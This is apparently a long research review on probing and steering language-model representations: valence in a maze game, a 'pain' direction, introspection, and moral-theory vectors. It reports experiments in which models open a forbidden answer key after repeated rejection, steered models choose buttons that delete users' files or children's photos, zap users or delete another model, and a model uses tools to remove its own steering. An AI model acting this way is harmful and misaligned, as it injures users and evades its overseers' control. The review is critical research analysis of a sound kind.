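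The difference between 2% and 19% is less clear than it looks. The distance fell by 0.0042 before training (interval −0.0072 to 0.0154) and by 0.0217 after training (interval 0.0097 to 0.0341), and these intervals overlap. The percentage after training is also higher partly because the starting distance was less than half as large (0.1125 against 0.2387). Random directions slightly increased the distance in the untrained model, so relative to them the reductions were 0.0097 before training and 0.0217 after.

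Steering, by contrast, had less effect after training. A push of the natural size changed 1.0% of moves, down from 3.8%, and a push six times as large changed 7%, down from half. The trained model's moves had become more fixed. It played an announced game and its unannounced twin identically from start to finish in 68% of cases, up from 30%, so any push was less likely to change a move. Steering therefore can't stand in for removal, since the model became harder to steer along the direction even though its dependence on the direction, if anything, increased.

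Gemma fits the pattern less well. Deleting the reading changed roughly half of all moves, so the team replaced it with its average from unannounced games. This reduced the difference between good and bad games from about 51% of moves to 45%, and a random direction had no effect. Gemma appears to use the direction a little even without maze training.

In the maze, steering worked even though the natural effect hardly needed the direction. The opposite also occurs, where a probe predicts behaviour but steering along its direction does no more than steering along a random one. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers seven times in a row and then gave it a chance to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved in 65% of cases, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Probes for frustration and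 desperation predicted when it would misbehave, but steering along the desperation direction lowered misbehaviour by 4.0 percentage points, about the same as a random direction (4.2). Jhaveri and colleagues used weak steering and treat this as weak evidence against a causal role.

### Does a feeling have to ignore expectations?

Li and colleagues reject the interpretation that the direction measures an outcome's valence regardless of what happened before it. They leave open that it measures a kind of valence that depends partly on expectation. This distinction is reasonable, since human feelings also depend on expectations.

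A questionnaire item about happiness would also fail Li and colleagues' discriminant test. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) asked 75 people to bet repeatedly on one of two cars and to rate their happiness every few rounds. The ratings followed the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the person's estimated chance of winning. A win that someone thought 80% likely counts as +0.2, and a win that seemed 20% likely counts as +0.8. In *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that mood in a gambling task depended more on the gap between a result and its expected value than on the expected value itself.

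The human results also predict which way the dependence should go, and the maze results mostly go the other way. An unexpected result should produce the stronger feeling. In the models of mood that both studies use, earlier surprises fade, so a result announced three turns earlier should have a weaker effect than fresh news. Yet with the numeric report, good and bad outcomes were easier to tell apart after an announcement in both Qwen models and in Gemma. Only GPT-oss-20B showed the reverse (AUROC 0.886 announced, 0.942 unannounced). This isn't a direct test, because AUROC measures how reliably two groups differ, not how strong each reaction is. But for the smaller models, a simpler and better explanation is that the conversation mentions the good or bad result twice instead of once, and the direction partly reflects the first mention.

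A false announcement would distinguish between the two accounts. Suppose the game announces ice cream, then reports that the wind has taken 15 points away. The reading should be lower than after a loss announced in advance if the direction represents something like disappointment, but higher if it partly reflects a memory of the word or emoji for something good.

History dependence is a greater problem for the functional welfare axis as Han and colleagues define it. Two players with the same score and the same prospects are doing equally well relative to the goal of collecting points, whether or not someone warned them about the wind, so an estimate of how well they are doing should be the same for both. Any difference is an error if valence is a running estimate of success, though it could be legitimate if valence is a feeling.

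It is unclear whether the original axis makes this error, because Li and colleagues fitted their direction on different games from Han and colleagues and read it at different tokens. When they applied Han and colleagues' extraction procedure to the trained model, the resulting vector kept 0.75 of its discrimination across histories at the last token of the prompt, compared with 0.22 before training. At the move token, the vector did not transfer in either model. Han and colleagues' axis may therefore depend less on history than the direction that failed the test, but only at the last token of the prompt.

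The tests also come from a single game, and three of the four original models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The models had to answer with one letter, without writing out any reasoning. A larger model that could reason about its situation might connect announced and unannounced results more closely. GPT-oss-20B, the largest model here, did have the highest retained excess.

Many people would expect valence to motivate action, which the game leaves out. Butlin proposes in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that a valenced state, leaving aside whether it is conscious, has to motivate a suitable response to whatever it evaluates, such as approaching something good or withdrawing from something bad. Announcements in the maze changed the models' moves, but no move could bring the ice cream closer or avoid the cupcake. Because the wind was unavoidable, Li and colleagues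 could change the information the model had without changing its outcome, but they could not test whether the direction makes a model avoid what it represents as bad.

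## Pain: does the direction do what pain does?

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted a direction for pain and steered models with it. They also offered the models a button that could switch the steering off, a way out that Li and colleagues' maze lacked.

They define pain as a state that is typically aversive, leads to attempts to avoid or end it, and disrupts normal reasoning or behaviour. This definition doesn't require the pain to be felt, but it is more demanding than Anthropic's definition of functional emotions and gives researchers more to test.

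### Separating pain from other unpleasant states

The core dataset has 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories describe pain: physical, psychological (such as grief), social (humiliation), moral (having to act against one's values) and cognitive (repeated failure or confusion). The other five are controls: fear, negative emotions such as anger, bad states of the world, harmless bodily sensations such as sunlight on the skin, and neutral statements. The team later added four more sets of control sentences, covering exciting experiences, neutral everyday content, sadness without injury, and "numb" cases, where someone is injured but feels no pain.

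They added "I feel:" to each sentence and recorded the activation at the last token. To get the direction, they subtracted the average activation for the five original controls from the average for the five pain categories, then removed the principal components that accounted for half the variance among the control sentences. They did this for 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, once with sentences built from a rigid template and once with more natural ones. Most of the later experiments use the direction from the natural sentences.

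On held-out natural sentences, the AUROC for pain against the controls ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, with a median of 0.98. Averaged static word vectors reached 0.84 to 0.88, so vocabulary alone is enough for much of this separation. The average cosine between directions from the template sentences and from the natural sentences was higher for the language models, at 0.61, than for the word vectors, at 0.14 to 0.30. In every model, the numb sentences scored below pain but above the other controls, so the direction responds partly to injury.

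Tagliabue and colleagues describe the pain direction as nearly orthogonal to the directions for fear and negative emotion, with average cosines of 0.12 (about 83°) and 0.21 (about 78°). But the baseline they subtracted to get the pain direction included texts about fear and negative emotion, while the baseline for the other two directions contained only neutral texts. When they used neutral texts as the baseline for all three, the cosines rose to 0.58 (about 55°) and 0.77 (about 40°).

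Suppose, for example, that unpleasantness is 1 for pain, fear, negative emotion and bad states of the world, and 0 for sunlight and neutral statements. Pain is then 1 point more unpleasant than the neutral statements, but only 0.4 points more than the average of the five controls. Subtracting that average removes most of the unpleasantness from the pain direction, however the model itself represents pain. The near-right angles therefore show that something consistent remains after the subtraction, but not that models represent pain as unrelated to other bad states.

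### Does the direction track harm to the model?

A representation of pain in general could respond equally to "I am in pain" and "she is in pain". To test whether the direction responds specifically to mistreatment of the model, the team wrote 420 short conversations. In some, the user gaslights, insults or threatens the model. In others, the user is grieving, ill or in crisis. The rest are ordinary conversations. The team measured the direction just before the model's reply and standardised the readings within each model.

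The average pain reading was +0.43 for harm aimed at the model, −0.60 for the user's suffering and −0.35 for ordinary conversations. Harm to the model scored higher than the user's suffering in all 25 models. Fear readings were lower for harm to the model (+0.16) than for the user's suffering (+0.38). The lowest pain reading was for users in physical pain (−1.43), below casual chat.

One group consists of hostility and pressure and the other of illness and grief, so they differ in more than who is harmed. In a control, the team changed lines such as "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", so that users insulted themselves. The pain reading fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the kind of insult, but stayed above the reading for ordinary conversations.

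Further controls make it doubtful that the direction represents harm to the model in particular. When the team swapped the roles and measured just before the user's turn, the gap between harm and the other speaker's suffering was almost as large (0.98, versus 1.07 before). The gap also remained when they told the model that it was Marie Curie or a talking teapot. The direction could therefore represent harm to whoever speaks next.

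Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, kept the insults the same and changed only their target. The user either addressed them to the assistant, planned to say them to a coworker, or had heard them from a partner. At the layers the original team used to extract the direction, all three models tested had lower pain readings for harm to the assistant than for the same harm to the coworker or user. When Ferrara rebuilt the direction at every layer, harm to the assistant clearly had the highest reading in 3 of 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, 6 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 15 of 64 in Qwen 2.5 32B. The direction does carry some information about whose pain it is, because first-person pain sentences moved the reading about twice as far as third-person ones, but whether the reading is highest for harm to the assistant depends on the layer.

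### The relief button

The button experiment follows research on animals, which sometimes give themselves painkillers when they are in pain. It used three sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct and worked like this:

1. The team fine-tuned each model on 1,684 examples so that it would stop answering that, as an AI, it doesn't experience pain. The examples mentioned neither pain nor buttons.
2. They told the model that it had two buttons. After each user message, it had to answer with the name of one of them.
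3. One button "relieves your pain", in most versions at a cost. It might make the model's next answer worse, delete the user's files or give the user a painful zap. The other button usually flipped a switch connected to nothing.
4. They steered the model with the pain vector from the start. In one condition, the first press of the relief button switched the steering off. In the sham condition it changed nothing. The model saw only "Done" in both.
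5. They continued the conversation for two more messages and checked whether the model pressed the relief button again.

They also ran the experiment without steering and with random vectors of the same length. The table shows the results for the 32B model, in percent.

| Cost of "relief" | First choice, no steering | First choice, random vector | First choice, pain vector | Pressed again, pain vector off | Pressed again, pain vector still on |
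|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 80.7 | 55.7 | 98.8 | 97.9 |
| Worse next answer | 0.7 | 18.8 | 25.0 | 56.9 | 88.4 |
| Deletes the user's files | 0.0 | 21.0 | 30.2 | 38.1 | 90.6 |
| Zaps the user | 1.5 | 33.9 | 52.2 | 58.2 | 97.3 |
| Deletes another model | 0.5 | 26.7 | 53.7 | 49.2 | 94.1 |
| Deletes photos of the user's children | 0.0 | 15.3 | 54.7 | 23.8 | 93.6 |

The comparison between the last two columns is better evidence than the text that steered models write. With the pain vector, models completed neutral prompts with statements about being worthless or a failure, but a direction that merely promoted such words could do the same. In the button task, the working and sham conditions have the same prompts, random seeds and history up to the first press. The model isn't told whether the steering has stopped, so the steering must cause the difference in later presses.

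The first version of *The Pain Axis* interpreted this difference as relief-seeking, and Euronews' *Can AI feel pain?* (2026) reported that models had chosen to harm users to escape a pain-like state. But perhaps steering simply makes the model choose harmful buttons, and the model goes back to avoiding them when the steering stops. As this simpler explanation predicts, the table shows a large difference for harmful buttons and little or none for the free one, which an unsteered model usually presses anyway.

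Tagliabue and colleagues then repeated the test with random vectors. On the next choice after the first press, the sham and working buttons differed by 58 percentage points with the pain vector and 52 with random vectors. They now say that repeated pressing tracks whether steering is on, and that the choices do not track relief.

### What the steered models choose

The revised paper includes a test with no promise of relief. The 32B model, steered with the pain vector, chose between an inert switch and a button described only as deleting the user's poems and the photos of their children. It chose the button 75% of the time, but 55% when the description added "relieves your pain but". The model also chose relief with no downside less often with the pain vector than without steering, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to end the state.

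The results still distinguish pain from other emotions, depending on the alternative. These are the rates at which the 32B model chose the destructive option:

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

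The lamp comparisons are good discriminant evidence. In a further check with 100 random directions, at most five matched the pain vector on each of four comparisons of this kind. However, 22 did at least as well as the pain vector on the original relief buttons.

When the team asked which button was "better" and which was "worse", the steered model named the harmful one in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts, so choosing that button doesn't show a preference for causing harm. General confusion doesn't fully explain the result either, because the model answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly, compared with 137 without steering. The pain vector may make the harmful option stand out, or weaken whatever normally keeps the model from choosing it.

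Fine-tuning doesn't explain the harmful choices either. When Ferrara ran the experiment on the released Qwen 32B, without the extra training, the model deleted the photos instead of turning on the lamp in 80.2% of trials with the pain vector and 29.2% with the sadness vector. In the 7B model without steering, fine-tuning did raise the rate of choosing relief that deleted the user's files, from 3.5% of trials to 22.8%.

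The order of the buttons matters much more. In Ferrara's test of the released 32B model, when steered with the pain vector, the model chose the relief button that deleted photos in 92.1% of trials when that button came first and 15.8% when it came second. Tagliabue and colleagues averaged over both orders, but they also found that the effects require a narrow range of steering strengths. Most choices were close to normal at half the usual strength, while at one and a half times the usual strength, the order of the buttons determined which one the model favoured.

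### Steered text and disruptive vectors

A steered model's own words could also affect its choices. If it has just written that it is worthless, that text might lead to a destructive choice even after the steering stops. The button task limits this problem by requiring one-word answers, but it doesn't compare how the model processes identical conversations with and without steering.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, made this comparison with a direction for positive and negative states in general. Each model first wrote, without steering, about two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. The researchers then had the model process the text again, steered it only during the passages about one zone, and turned steering off when it chose where to continue. In five of seven models, positive steering made the model favour that zone and negative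 steering made it avoid the zone, although the text was the same in every condition.

So steering can affect later choices without any steered text. But the effect was about as large when the model predicted the choice of someone who had never visited either zone. The model may therefore have stored something like "this zone is bad" rather than a memory of feeling bad there.

Berg and Kaiser also tested whether a model would escape any disruptive vector. They gave OLMo-2 32B tools to change its own steering, and it removed the negative direction significantly more often than random ones. In a test of the pain direction with the same method, OLMo called an unexplained reset tool on 2% to 5% of turns, compared with 7% to 9% for random directions. In separate runs with the negative direction, it called the tool on 21% to 35% of turns. The method can therefore detect behavior that looks like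 escape, but it hasn't detected any with the pain direction.

The way the team built the pain direction may be part of the reason. They subtracted much of what pain shares with other unpleasant states, and that shared part could be what leads a model to remove a state. Running the test with a pain direction built against neutral texts would check this. The button experiments also lack directions for joy and anger, and their random vectors match the pain vector in length but not in how much they disrupt the output.

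There is little evidence that the direction causes harmful choices without steering. In 140 conversations where users insulted or gaslit the model, it never chose the harm-only button in 560 first choices, although such conversations raise the pain reading. Removing the direction left responses to hostile users essentially unchanged in 24 of the 25 models, but the models had shown no distress in these conversations before the removal, so there was little to change.

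### Can models report the state themselves?

A model's own reports would be useful additional evidence, because they don't depend on a researcher's choice of buttons. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found that some models can sometimes detect and name a concept researchers have injected into their activations. But a model might also infer its state from what it has just written, as any reader could. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore count a report as introspection only if the process behind it is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same or less computation.

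Ferrara applied this standard to pain. The models worked on neutral tasks with the pain vector added, then answered questions about whether anything had changed. For comparison, they answered the same questions about the same transcript without the vector. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and steering strength, the 7B and 8B models never named the injected pain. In the remaining combination, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials with the vector and 3 of 120 without it.

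Leaving the steering on during the question didn't help. At about the original strength, models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At a higher strength, Llama named it in 37.8% of reports about itself, but also in 38.3% of its judgements of a neutral passage written by someone else. The 37.8% would have looked like successful introspection without this comparison.

A linear probe could tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy at the point where the model's report begins, so the information was available. Ferrara also trained models to report it perfectly. But when Ferrara trained a Qwen model on pain and five other directions, the model called sadness "pain" in every trial. The training seems to have taught the model to label particular vectors, as a probe does, rather than giving it a general ability to describe its states.

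Numerical ratings might pick up weaker signals. Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, asked small models to rate their wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9 during ordinary conversations. The most likely digit hardly varied, so Martorell averaged all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if a model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, its rating is 7.4. In Llama 3.2 3B, these ratings had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 with probe readings taken before the question.

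The current version, titled *Don't Ask*, reaches a much less optimistic conclusion. It finds that the question shifts the probe readings, and that the ratings mostly track the readings after this shift. Even that relation is hard to interpret, because the later activations are already producing the rating. Steering changes the ratings in the expected direction, so they depend on the activations. But in six of seven models, a concept's ratings were on average more closely related to another concept's probe than to its own. A model's ratings of itself were also almost as closely related to its ratings of the user as to its ratings of "the assistant". Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, were no better at reporting their specific state before the question.

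Self-reports from these models therefore can't confirm that the pain direction represents pain. The absence of a report isn't good evidence against it either, because the same models' self-reports omitted a state that probes could detect and that changed the models' choices.

### Pain-like function and felt pain

Tagliabue and colleagues think the results could still matter for AI welfare. They compare the steered models to animals that stop trying to escape after pain they could not avoid. On this interpretation, the lack of relief-seeking is a sign of passive coping, which would fit the text the steered models wrote about worthlessness and failure. They also note that some philosophers think unconscious pain can matter morally. They recommend using the weakest steering that works.

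The passive-coping interpretation came after the tests for relief-seeking had failed, and it needs its own test. In animals, this kind of helplessness depends on whether they could stop earlier pain. Researchers could give some models a working off-switch and others one that does nothing, then see which models use a new switch. If earlier control made no difference, the comparison with helpless animals would lose most of its support. Deleting photos instead of turning on a lamp also doesn't look much like passive coping.

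A more sceptical interpretation is that the vector makes a model write and act like a character in distress. Tagliabue and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out this interpretation or the possibility that the direction represents only the concept of pain. In *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to public claims that the experiment showed models feeling pain. The debate came after a programmer released an "AI torture chamber" that steered small models towards pain-related language. Berg condemned it as "gratuitously cruel".

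Someone could share Berg's objection without believing that the models suffered, for example out of caution or because of what such a project encourages in people. The experiments can't settle whether a model feels anything, since people who disagree about that could accept every choice and probe reading. The results are still relevant to whether the direction functions like pain, and the models' failure to try to end the state is evidence against that under the team's own definition.

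## Kantian and utilitarian vectors: comparing a vector with its rival

The pain experiments were most informative where they compared the pain vector with vectors for fear and sadness, which are closer rivals than random directions. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, turn this comparison into a formal test and apply it to two moral theories. Kantian deontologists judge an act by the rule it follows, and act utilitarians judge it by the welfare it produces. Both might refuse to deceive a friend, the Kantian because deception treats the friend merely as a means and the utilitarian because the lie would do more harm than good. Since the two often reach the same decision, a vector that controls Kantian reasoning should change the reasons a model gives, and change them in a way that a utilitarian vector does not.

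### Why a random vector is too easy to beat

To build a Kantian vector, researchers can subtract a model's activations under a neutral instruction, which asks for a decision and reasons, from its activations under an instruction to apply Kantian ethics. The Kantian instruction adds both a request for a moral theory and the choice of Kant's, so the vector might only make the model theorise more about ethics in general. Steering with such a vector would still outperform no steering and steering with a random vector, because neither involves a request for a moral theory.

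Results for other vectors show how much the choice of comparison matters. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task. It reports that the right vector had a normalised effect of 0.824 in a Llama model, while four comparison vectors of the same length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In a Qwen model, the right vector also looks successful when compared only with a random vector (0.544 against 0.175), but three other structured vectors had larger effects, from 0.612 to 0.665.

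Random vectors are a weak comparison because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the vector under test. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured this in Qwen3-14B, where the cosines between random directions and an anti-sycophancy vector had a standard deviation of only 0.014. None of 320 random directions had as large an effect as the anti-sycophancy vector.

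They also built 320 control vectors from the same pairs of texts, randomly swapping which text in each pair counted as the positive example. Four of these had a larger effect than the original vector, so the original failed their strict test. But all four had cosines above 0.8 with the original, which makes them partly copies of it, so the failure doesn't show that the original lacks specificity. Random directions have the opposite problem of being too different from the original vector.

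Research on moral reasoning had mostly relied on the weaker comparison, with random vectors. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, found a direction that separates questions about rules from questions about consequences. In Qwen 2.5 7B, steering along this direction shifted the model's judgements about 2.3 times as far as steering along two random vectors did. However, steering one way along it made "acceptable" more likely for every type of question, as a general push towards approval would.

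Shi argues against that explanation with ten scenarios in which the rule question and the consequence question have opposite right answers. Steering corrected three answers to the rule questions and changed no answers to the consequence questions. But Shi suggests that the model was too confident about the consequence questions for steering to change its answers. A general push towards approval would leave confident answers unchanged too.

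Probes can also depend on how a question is worded. On newly written questions, Shi's probe identified the type of question 59.4% of the time, compared with 75.0% for a simple keyword detector. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) had also found in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* that probes for five ethical theories partly depended on the wording of benchmark templates.

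### How the competing-target test works

Xu and Sun's test uses the rival theory's vector as the control:

1. Build a Kantian and a utilitarian vector with the same recipe and the same dilemmas.
2. Have the model answer new dilemmas with each vector, and without steering.
3. Score every answer for both theories. The judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points for the moral standard the answer uses, for how it applies that standard to the case, and for how well this supports the conclusion. The total divided by six is a score between 0 and 1.
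4. Compare the scores under the two vectors.

Answers score points on the rubric for applying a theory, not for naming it. *Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) reports finely adjustable control over the same two theories, but it counts an answer as utilitarian if utilitarianism is the only one of the two that the answer mentions. An answer could pass without any utilitarian reasoning.

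Two quantities summarise the comparison. Selectivity describes what one vector, or one instruction, does to the two scores:

selectivity = (change in the target's score) − (change in the rival's score)

Both changes are relative to the unsteered answer. Specificity compares the two vectors on a single score:

specificity = (target's score with its own vector) − (target's score with the rival's vector)

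Here is an example with invented scores:

| Invented example | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Kantian vector | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.20 over the unsteered model, but it also raises the utilitarian score by 0.18, so its selectivity is 0.20 − 0.18 = 0.02. The utilitarian vector raises the Kantian score almost as much as the Kantian vector does, so the specificity for Kantian ethics is 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02. For utilitarianism, it is 0.60 − 0.58 = 0.02. Comparing the Kantian vector only with the unsteered model would make it look successful, even though the utilitarian vector has nearly the same effect.

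Xu and Sun report the average of the two specificities because one vector may be stronger overall than the other. Suppose the Kantian vector raised both scores by 0.20 and the utilitarian vector raised both by 0.10. Neither vector would favour its own theory, but the specificity would be +0.10 for Kantian ethics and −0.10 for utilitarianism. The average would correctly be zero.

### How to show that a useful difference is absent

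A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a large difference. In an equivalence test, researchers first decide how large a difference would have to be to matter, then check whether the data rule out a difference that large.

Xu and Sun set this margin at 1/12 (about 0.083), or half a point on the six-point rubric. They conclude that a useful difference is absent only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the average specificity is below 1/12 and another statistical test agrees. In Llama, for example, the difference-of-means vectors had an average specificity of 0.033 with an upper bound of 0.054, which is low enough to rule out a useful difference. A later experiment with OLMo gave a lower average, 0.02, but its interval extended to 0.09, so they classed the result as undetermined.

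The test can't show that the specificity is exactly zero, and someone who cares about smaller effects could reject the margin as too wide. But it supports a stronger conclusion than "we found nothing", which is all that most of the null results on personality and risk-taking can support.

### Instructions separate the theories, but the vectors do not

Xu and Sun tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B. For each model, they built 48 vectors from 64 dilemmas in two published collections. They varied the theory, the collection, the sample of dilemmas, whether the instruction came before or after the dilemma, and whether they computed the vector with a difference of means, a principal component or a linear probe. They then added the vectors at layer 20 of 32 while the models answered eight dilemmas that they had not used to build or adjust the vectors.

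For comparison, they asked the models to apply each theory, either just by name or with a definition. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored the answers.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of an instruction that names the theory | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Selectivity of an instruction that defines it | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Highest upper bound on the vectors' specificity | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
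| Identical answers from the two vectors, weaker steering | 20% | 19% | 59% |
| Identical answers from the two vectors, stronger steering | 5% | 8% | 31% |

The instructions almost completely separated the Kantian and utilitarian theories, but every combination of vector recipe and strength stayed below the margin. The result for the difference-of-means vectors held on 24 more dilemmas.

In one dilemma, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can follow school policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo's answer was to follow the policy, and it scored 0.83 for both Kantian ethics and utilitarianism. When OLMo was told to apply Kantian ethics, its answer was that nobody could will falsifying evidence as a universal rule, and it scored 1 for Kantian ethics and 0 for utilitarianism. With either vector, the answer was nearly the same as without steering, and both scores stayed at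 0.83. The answer with the Kantian vector even added a remark about a consequence, the school's reputation.

The identical answers are useful evidence whichever judge is used, because any consistent judge has to give the same scores to texts that match word for word. In Llama, all the matching answers differed from the unsteered one, so both vectors had changed the answer in the same way. In Qwen, most of the matching answers were the same as the unsteered one, which is weaker evidence that the vectors do the same thing.

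That points to a weakness of the main experiment, whose vectors had little effect. Even the stronger steering was only a sixth to a half as large as the average shift that the instructions caused in the activations. On the held-out dilemmas, no set of vectors met Xu and Sun's standard for usefulness, which includes raising the score for the set's theory by at least 1/12. Two vectors that barely change anything will look interchangeable whatever they represent, so the experiments with stronger steering matter more.

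The scores also depend on model judges, with no independent human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 rescored some of the answers and gave every set of vectors it covered the same classification as the main judge. But its Kantian scores correlated only 0.22 to 0.34 with the main judge's, compared with 0.43 to 0.68 for the utilitarian scores. The judges can clearly tell the theories apart when a model follows an explicit instruction, but it is less certain that they would detect a subtle shift towards Kantian reasoning.

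### What the two vectors share

Any pair of vectors can be split into a part they share and a part that differs:

s = (v_K + v_U) / 2  and  d = (v_K − v_U) / 2

The Kantian vector v_K is then s + d, and the utilitarian vector v_U is s − d. If both have length 1 and their cosine is c, then d accounts for (1 − c)/2 of each vector's squared length. The average cosines were 0.85 to 0.90, so only 5% to 8% of the squared length distinguishes the two theories.

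To find out what the shared part represents, Xu and Sun recorded the models' activations under an instruction to apply an unspecified ethical framework. The shared part was closer to the effect of this generic instruction than to the effect of adding an unrelated paragraph. Vectors for virtue ethics and two other moral theories also contained it. Vectors for an economic and a legal perspective contained much of it, and the part those two shared had a cosine of about 0.7 with the ethical shared part. The Kantian vector therefore seems to represent mostly a request to answer from some stated perspective.

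However, the request isn't quite neutral. Steering with the shared part alone moved answers towards Kantian ethics in all three models, but the effect was clearly larger than that of a random direction only in OLMo.

Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, found the same problem with 21 workplace values, such as confidentiality and innovation. They first compared answers that followed all the values relevant to a scenario with answers that violated all of them. The cosines between the resulting vectors averaged 0.91 to 0.94, because each vector mostly represented compliance in general. They then compared answers to two prompts that differed in only one value, which lowered the average size of the cosines to about 0.1 in two models and 0.45 in a third.

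Steering with the less similar vectors still didn't change each value separately. The team steered with each value's vector and divided the average change in compliance with that value by the average size of the changes in the others. A ratio above 1 would mean that compliance with the intended value rose by more than the others changed on average. The ratios were −0.53, −0.14 and 0.45, so in two models compliance with the intended value fell. Noise may explain some of the lower similarity, because in one of the models only 384 pairs of answers across all 21 values passed the quality checks. Directions estimated from so few examples can be nearly at right angles by chance.

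### Stronger steering, and a test with tone

Xu and Sun next steered with vectors as long as the average shift caused by the instructions, and then twice as long. Most pairs still had a specificity near zero. In OLMo, three kinds of edit reached the margin, with specificities of 0.12 to 0.16, but in all three even the utilitarian vector lowered the utilitarian score. A pair can therefore have a positive specificity when one of its vectors doesn't promote its own theory. In Llama, one pair reached 0.09 at layer 26, but pairs at nearby layers did not reach the margin.

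One remedy is to remove what the two vectors share and steer only along the axis that separates the theories. At its natural length, this axis produced about a tenth of the selectivity that the instructions achieved, no more than a random direction did. Stronger steering produced between a quarter and four-tenths before the answers became too incoherent or inaccurate, compared with at most an eighth for random directions. The models therefore have a direction that affects the choice of theory, but steering along it is much less effective than giving an instruction.

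The shared part explains why the original vectors behave alike, but not why the separating axis is so weak. Another experiment suggests an explanation. The researchers took the activations at the last token of a prompt with a Kantian or utilitarian instruction and copied them, at every layer, into a run with the neutral instruction. The model then predicted the same next token as it would have with the real instruction, but its full answers hardly differed between the theories. When the instruction is written in the prompt, the model can attend to the instruction's tokens throughout its answer. Copying changes the activations at only one token, so most of that information is missing.

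To check that their test can be passed, they repeated it with an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. The cosine between the two tone vectors was only 0.2 to 0.5. At twice the natural length, each vector moved answers towards its own tone, and their average specificity was 0.22 to 0.28, well above the margin. This was between 25% and 40% of the specificity that instructions about tone achieved.

This result shows that the recipe doesn't always produce interchangeable vectors. It fits the explanation that vectors fail when they share too much, but it is only one successful pair, and tone differs from moral reasoning in other ways. A model can sound optimistic by choosing cheerful words, while a Kantian argument has to connect a principle to the case and then to a decision. Testing several more pairs with different amounts of overlap would help show whether the overlap or these other differences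 explain the failure.

Xu and Sun's experiments mostly edit one layer of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they don't rule out better methods. Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, for example, extract directions that separate the two theories, edit where they find that the theories' pathways diverge, and test other models. Xu and Sun's results don't refute Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci's claim of control, but they are a good reason to repeat the experiments and score the reasoning itself.

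### A logic repair that only changed the label

Steering a model towards the right answer can hide a similar confusion. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B on simple logic problems. Given "Alice is married to Bob", the model should label "Alice is married to Alice" a contradiction. Instead, it labelled every contradiction in the test an "entailment", meaning that the statement follows.

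They built a vector by subtracting activations for wrong answers from activations for right ones, and added it near the end of the network. When they steered only on contradictions, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. They then steered on 500 problems where "entailment" was correct and the model already did well. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model wrongly answered "contradiction" on 298 of them.

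The vector apparently encoded the label, because all the right answers used to build it ended in "contradiction" and all the wrong ones in "entailment". Two further checks support this explanation. Adding a constant to the score of the word "contradiction" gave the same accuracies as steering. Steering only at the label had the full effect, while steering only during the written reasoning had none.

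The results for weaker steering are less clear. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength fixes the contradictions without damaging the other problems, but their table shows 100% accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1, compared with 69.6% without steering. That baseline is about the share of entailment problems in the whole dataset, which suggests that the 100% covers both entailments and contradictions. A label bias could still produce this result. If the model favoured "entailment" less strongly on contradictions than on entailment problems, a small constant push towards "contradiction" could correct its answers on the former without changing those on the latter. The main evidence also comes from a single small model, because the Qwen model they tested was right on only 45.2% of the entailment problems before steering.

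### Does steering work better in larger models?

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, towards concepts such as Paris. They used a fixed multiple of each raw difference vector at a fixed layer. The effect grew steadily with model size, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that larger models have more controllable concepts.

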